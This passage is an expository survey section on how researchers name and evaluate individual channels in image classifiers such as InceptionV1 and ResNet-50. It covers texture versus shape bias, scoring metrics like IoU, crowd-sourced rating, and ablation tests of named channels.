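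The OpenAI researchers who studied the channel treated it as an example of how subjective naming can be. They thought InceptionV1 mostly separates abstract shapes from real objects, but that layer 4a lies at the transition between them. The name still affects how someone reads a circuit. A large weight from a "cup rim" channel to a car detector would look like a mistake, but the same weight would make sense if the channel were called "tilted circle", because most wheels in photographs are seen at an angle.

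### Objects, textures and accompanying cues

Researchers disagree about how many of the names given to channels accurately describe what the channels respond to. The rotation experiment and the detailed work on curve detectors suggest that many features track properties people can put into words. But sceptics suspect that people name channels after objects when the channels are responding to simpler cues that usually accompany those objects, above all texture.

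The best-known evidence for the second view comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), which used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, GoogLeNet about 31% and ResNet-50 about 22%. After training on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings, a ResNet-50 chose the shape about 81% of the time. The architecture therefore doesn't force a network to rely on texture, and the training images strongly affect whether it does.

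In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual interpretation. They object to tests that force a network to choose between two conflicting cues, so they removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured the loss of accuracy. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Newer training methods and architectures, including the convolutional ConvNeXt, reduced this dependence. On this view, older networks can recognise the parts of a shape but make less use of how the parts fit together.

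Both experiments test the network's final answer, so they don't show what a single channel does. A network can contain excellent curve detectors and still give texture more weight when it chooses a class. People can also name textures. If a "dog" channel turns out to detect fur, that counts against the name "dog", but the channel still tracks a property people can describe.

Single channels provide some support for the sceptics. Zhou and colleagues followed channels through training and found two that first detected roads, one of which later detected cars and the other aeroplanes. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, a channel that responded to jets also responded to white ellipsoids. SemanticLens found a channel in one ResNet-50 that responded to a mop-like texture, which the network used both for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A more extensively trained ResNet-50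 had a separate feature for the dog. More training may therefore make some object names more accurate, though this is a single example.

### Does a name predict activations?

A name should help people predict when a channel will be active, but many of the usual scores are poor measures of this. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a channel that detects pets. They use six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the channel is active for the first three:

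| Name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right name. The first score is the same for "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't rule out names that are too general, while the second is the same for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it doesn't rule out names that are too specific.

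They turned this into two tests for 18 scores. One test starts with the set of images that fit a correct name and randomly removes half of them, and the other adds random images until the set doubles. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five did so consistently: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve. The rest mostly failed because features are rare. Suppose a channel is active for 10 of 10,000 images, exactly those that show a certain object. If the name wrongly covers another 10 images, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, while its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

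Asking people whether a name fits the images that most activate a channel, as Network Dissection did, amounts to computing only the first score in the table. A test that generates images from the name has the opposite bias. Pictures generated for "black cat" will activate a channel that detects all cats, and the test includes no white cats to show that the name is too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) therefore has good reason to combine two kinds of test. It measures a channel's response to generated images, and how well the channel's activations on held-out photographs correlate with an automatic estimate of how well the name fits each photograph.

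Such a correlation is difficult to measure with human raters. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that online raters gave wrong answers about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 photographs contain an object, a rater with that error rate would find about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers concentrated on informative images, mainly those where the channel was strongly active and an automatic model had detected the concept, and then corrected for this selection. They also combined the votes with an estimate of how likely raters were to be wrong. These methods cut the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

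They tested names for 100 random channels in the last stage of a ResNet-50. The automatic scores in the table come from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They cover the whole layer, except for MAIA, which the researchers ran on only 100 channels because of its cost:

| Method | Correlation, automatic | Correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (fits all activation levels) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
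| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| INVERT (chooses among class labels) | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (language model) | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MAIA (language model that can edit images) | 0.14 | 0.12 |

All of these correlations are low. At 0.18, the name accounts for about 3% of the variation in the channel's activation (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Rater errors lower the figures, and a name that either applies or doesn't can't match every change in activation strength. MILAN and the original Network Dissection did worse in the automatic comparison, at 0.09 and 0.12, so the researchers left them out of the human study.

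The best method was the only one designed to explain the full range of activations. The methods based on language models tended to give overly specific descriptions of the strongest activations, and were less consistent. MAIA can edit images to test its descriptions, but people gave it the lowest scores. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores rank the methods in the same order as people do, but the match is only approximate for the ResNet-50. There, Describe-and-Dissect rises from fourth place to second, although most differences between the middle methods are small compared with the uncertainty.

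These correlations may even overstate how well the names predict neurons' responses to new images. The study used the same ImageNet photographs to choose the names and to test them, except for methods that require their own dataset. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by three of the same researchers, advises against this because a name can fit the chosen images by chance.

The correlation is low partly because each channel gets only one name. Linear Explanations can also describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the automatic test, the correlation for a version that used ImageNet's labels rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could combine concepts, using about four on average. One would expect this improvement if many channels are polysemantic.

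Naming methods can also discard where in the image a channel is active. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine its names step by step, first reduces each channel to one number per image, as did the human study for the ResNet-50. A name chosen this way may describe the kind of photograph in which the channel is active rather than the object that activates it.

### Does changing the named property change the class score?

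A name can predict activations well even if the channel has no effect on the class. To test for an effect, Shi and colleagues used several naming methods to pick the five channels that best matched each ImageNet class, then doubled the channels' activations or set them to zero. Their ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.1% before the changes:

| How the channels were chosen | Change when doubled | Change when set to zero |
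|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | +0.8 points | −3.0 points |
| Highest activation | +2.3 | −9.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.1 | −12.3 |
| MICLIP | +5.3 | −17.2 |

The channels matter for their classes, and MICLIP finds the most influential ones. MICLIP has an advantage because it is trained on the network's predictions as well as the images. A version trained only on the predictions had an even larger effect (+5.7 and −18.0 points). In a vision transformer, zeroing the channels chosen by CLIP-Dissect or MICLIP changed accuracy by only 0.04 points.

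Setting a channel to zero, however, does not test whether its name is correct. If a channel named "sports car" really responds to asphalt, setting it to zero may still lower the accuracy for sports cars. Testing the name requires changing the named property in the image.

SemanticLens comes closer to doing so. The names it gave to features suggested that a ResNet-50 recognised oxen partly by palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The researchers generated pictures of these cues without an ox and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups, where 1 means perfectly and 0.5 means not at all. The value was above 0.98 when the pictures contained only one of the three cues, so the network was seldom misled. It fell to 0.91 when they contained all three, and "ox" was then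 among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of the pictures.

This is good evidence that the combination raises the score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the named properties. The generated pictures may have other things in common with the ox photographs, such as dry fields or bright sunlight. A stricter test would add a palm tree to an existing photograph and measure both the "palm tree" channel and the "ox" score. Repeating the test with the channel held at its original value would show whether the effect passes through that channel. If the score still rises just as much, the palm tree affects it in some other way.

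The same test would work for the car classifier. Replacing the road with grass should lower the activation of a channel named "asphalt". If the replacement also lowers the "car" score, and holding the channel at its original activation prevents most of that drop, the name is right and the network uses the channel as the name suggests.

### Features that have no word

A method that chooses names from a list can't find one that isn't on it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a channel that detects the corner of a room, which Broden doesn't include. A channel for the legs of wooden stools might also count as uninterpretable, despite its precise meaning, because it covers only a small part of each chair and so would get a low score for "chair".

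CLIP-Dissect returns the best word on its list even if none of them fits. *From Colors to Classes* therefore excludes channels below a minimum similarity. SemanticLens leaves a channel unnamed if no text matches it better than an empty prompt does, and marks it for inspection by hand. This first revealed the palm trees and Indian people in the ox example, along with watermarks. All three have ordinary names that were missing from the list. The paper describes one of these channels, number 179, as long-furred animals on grass in one passage and as Indian people in another. This could be a misprint, or the channel may have two meanings, in which case a single name would hide one of them.

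Other features have no ordinary name. Researchers invented the term "high-low frequency detector" after finding such channels, so no earlier list of common English words would have contained it. An invented name is useful if it comes with a definition that others can test. An analyst can also number a feature without naming it, and still record which images activate it, which weights build it and what happens when it is removed.

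Some features are better described by a scale than by a word. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for such scales in the first two layers of InceptionV1. They collected activations from a million images and used independent component analysis to find directions whose values were as independent of one another as possible. They then optimised a series of images for points along each direction. In one series from the first layer, vertical stripes became steadily finer, and in another, the dark and light sides of an edge changed places.

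They first tried the method on artificial filters that differed in stripe width, angle and the order of light and dark. It recovered all three properties, whereas non-negative matrix factorisation, which worked well for grouping weights, recovered none. In InceptionV1, it found every scale they had expected from an earlier catalogue of the network's channels. But they had to judge by eye whether each series matched an expectation, and Dey and colleagues warn that people are more likely to notice a change they are already looking for. Later layers are harder because nobody knows in advance which scales to expect. One safeguard would be to have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis describe the images, and then to test that description on new images.
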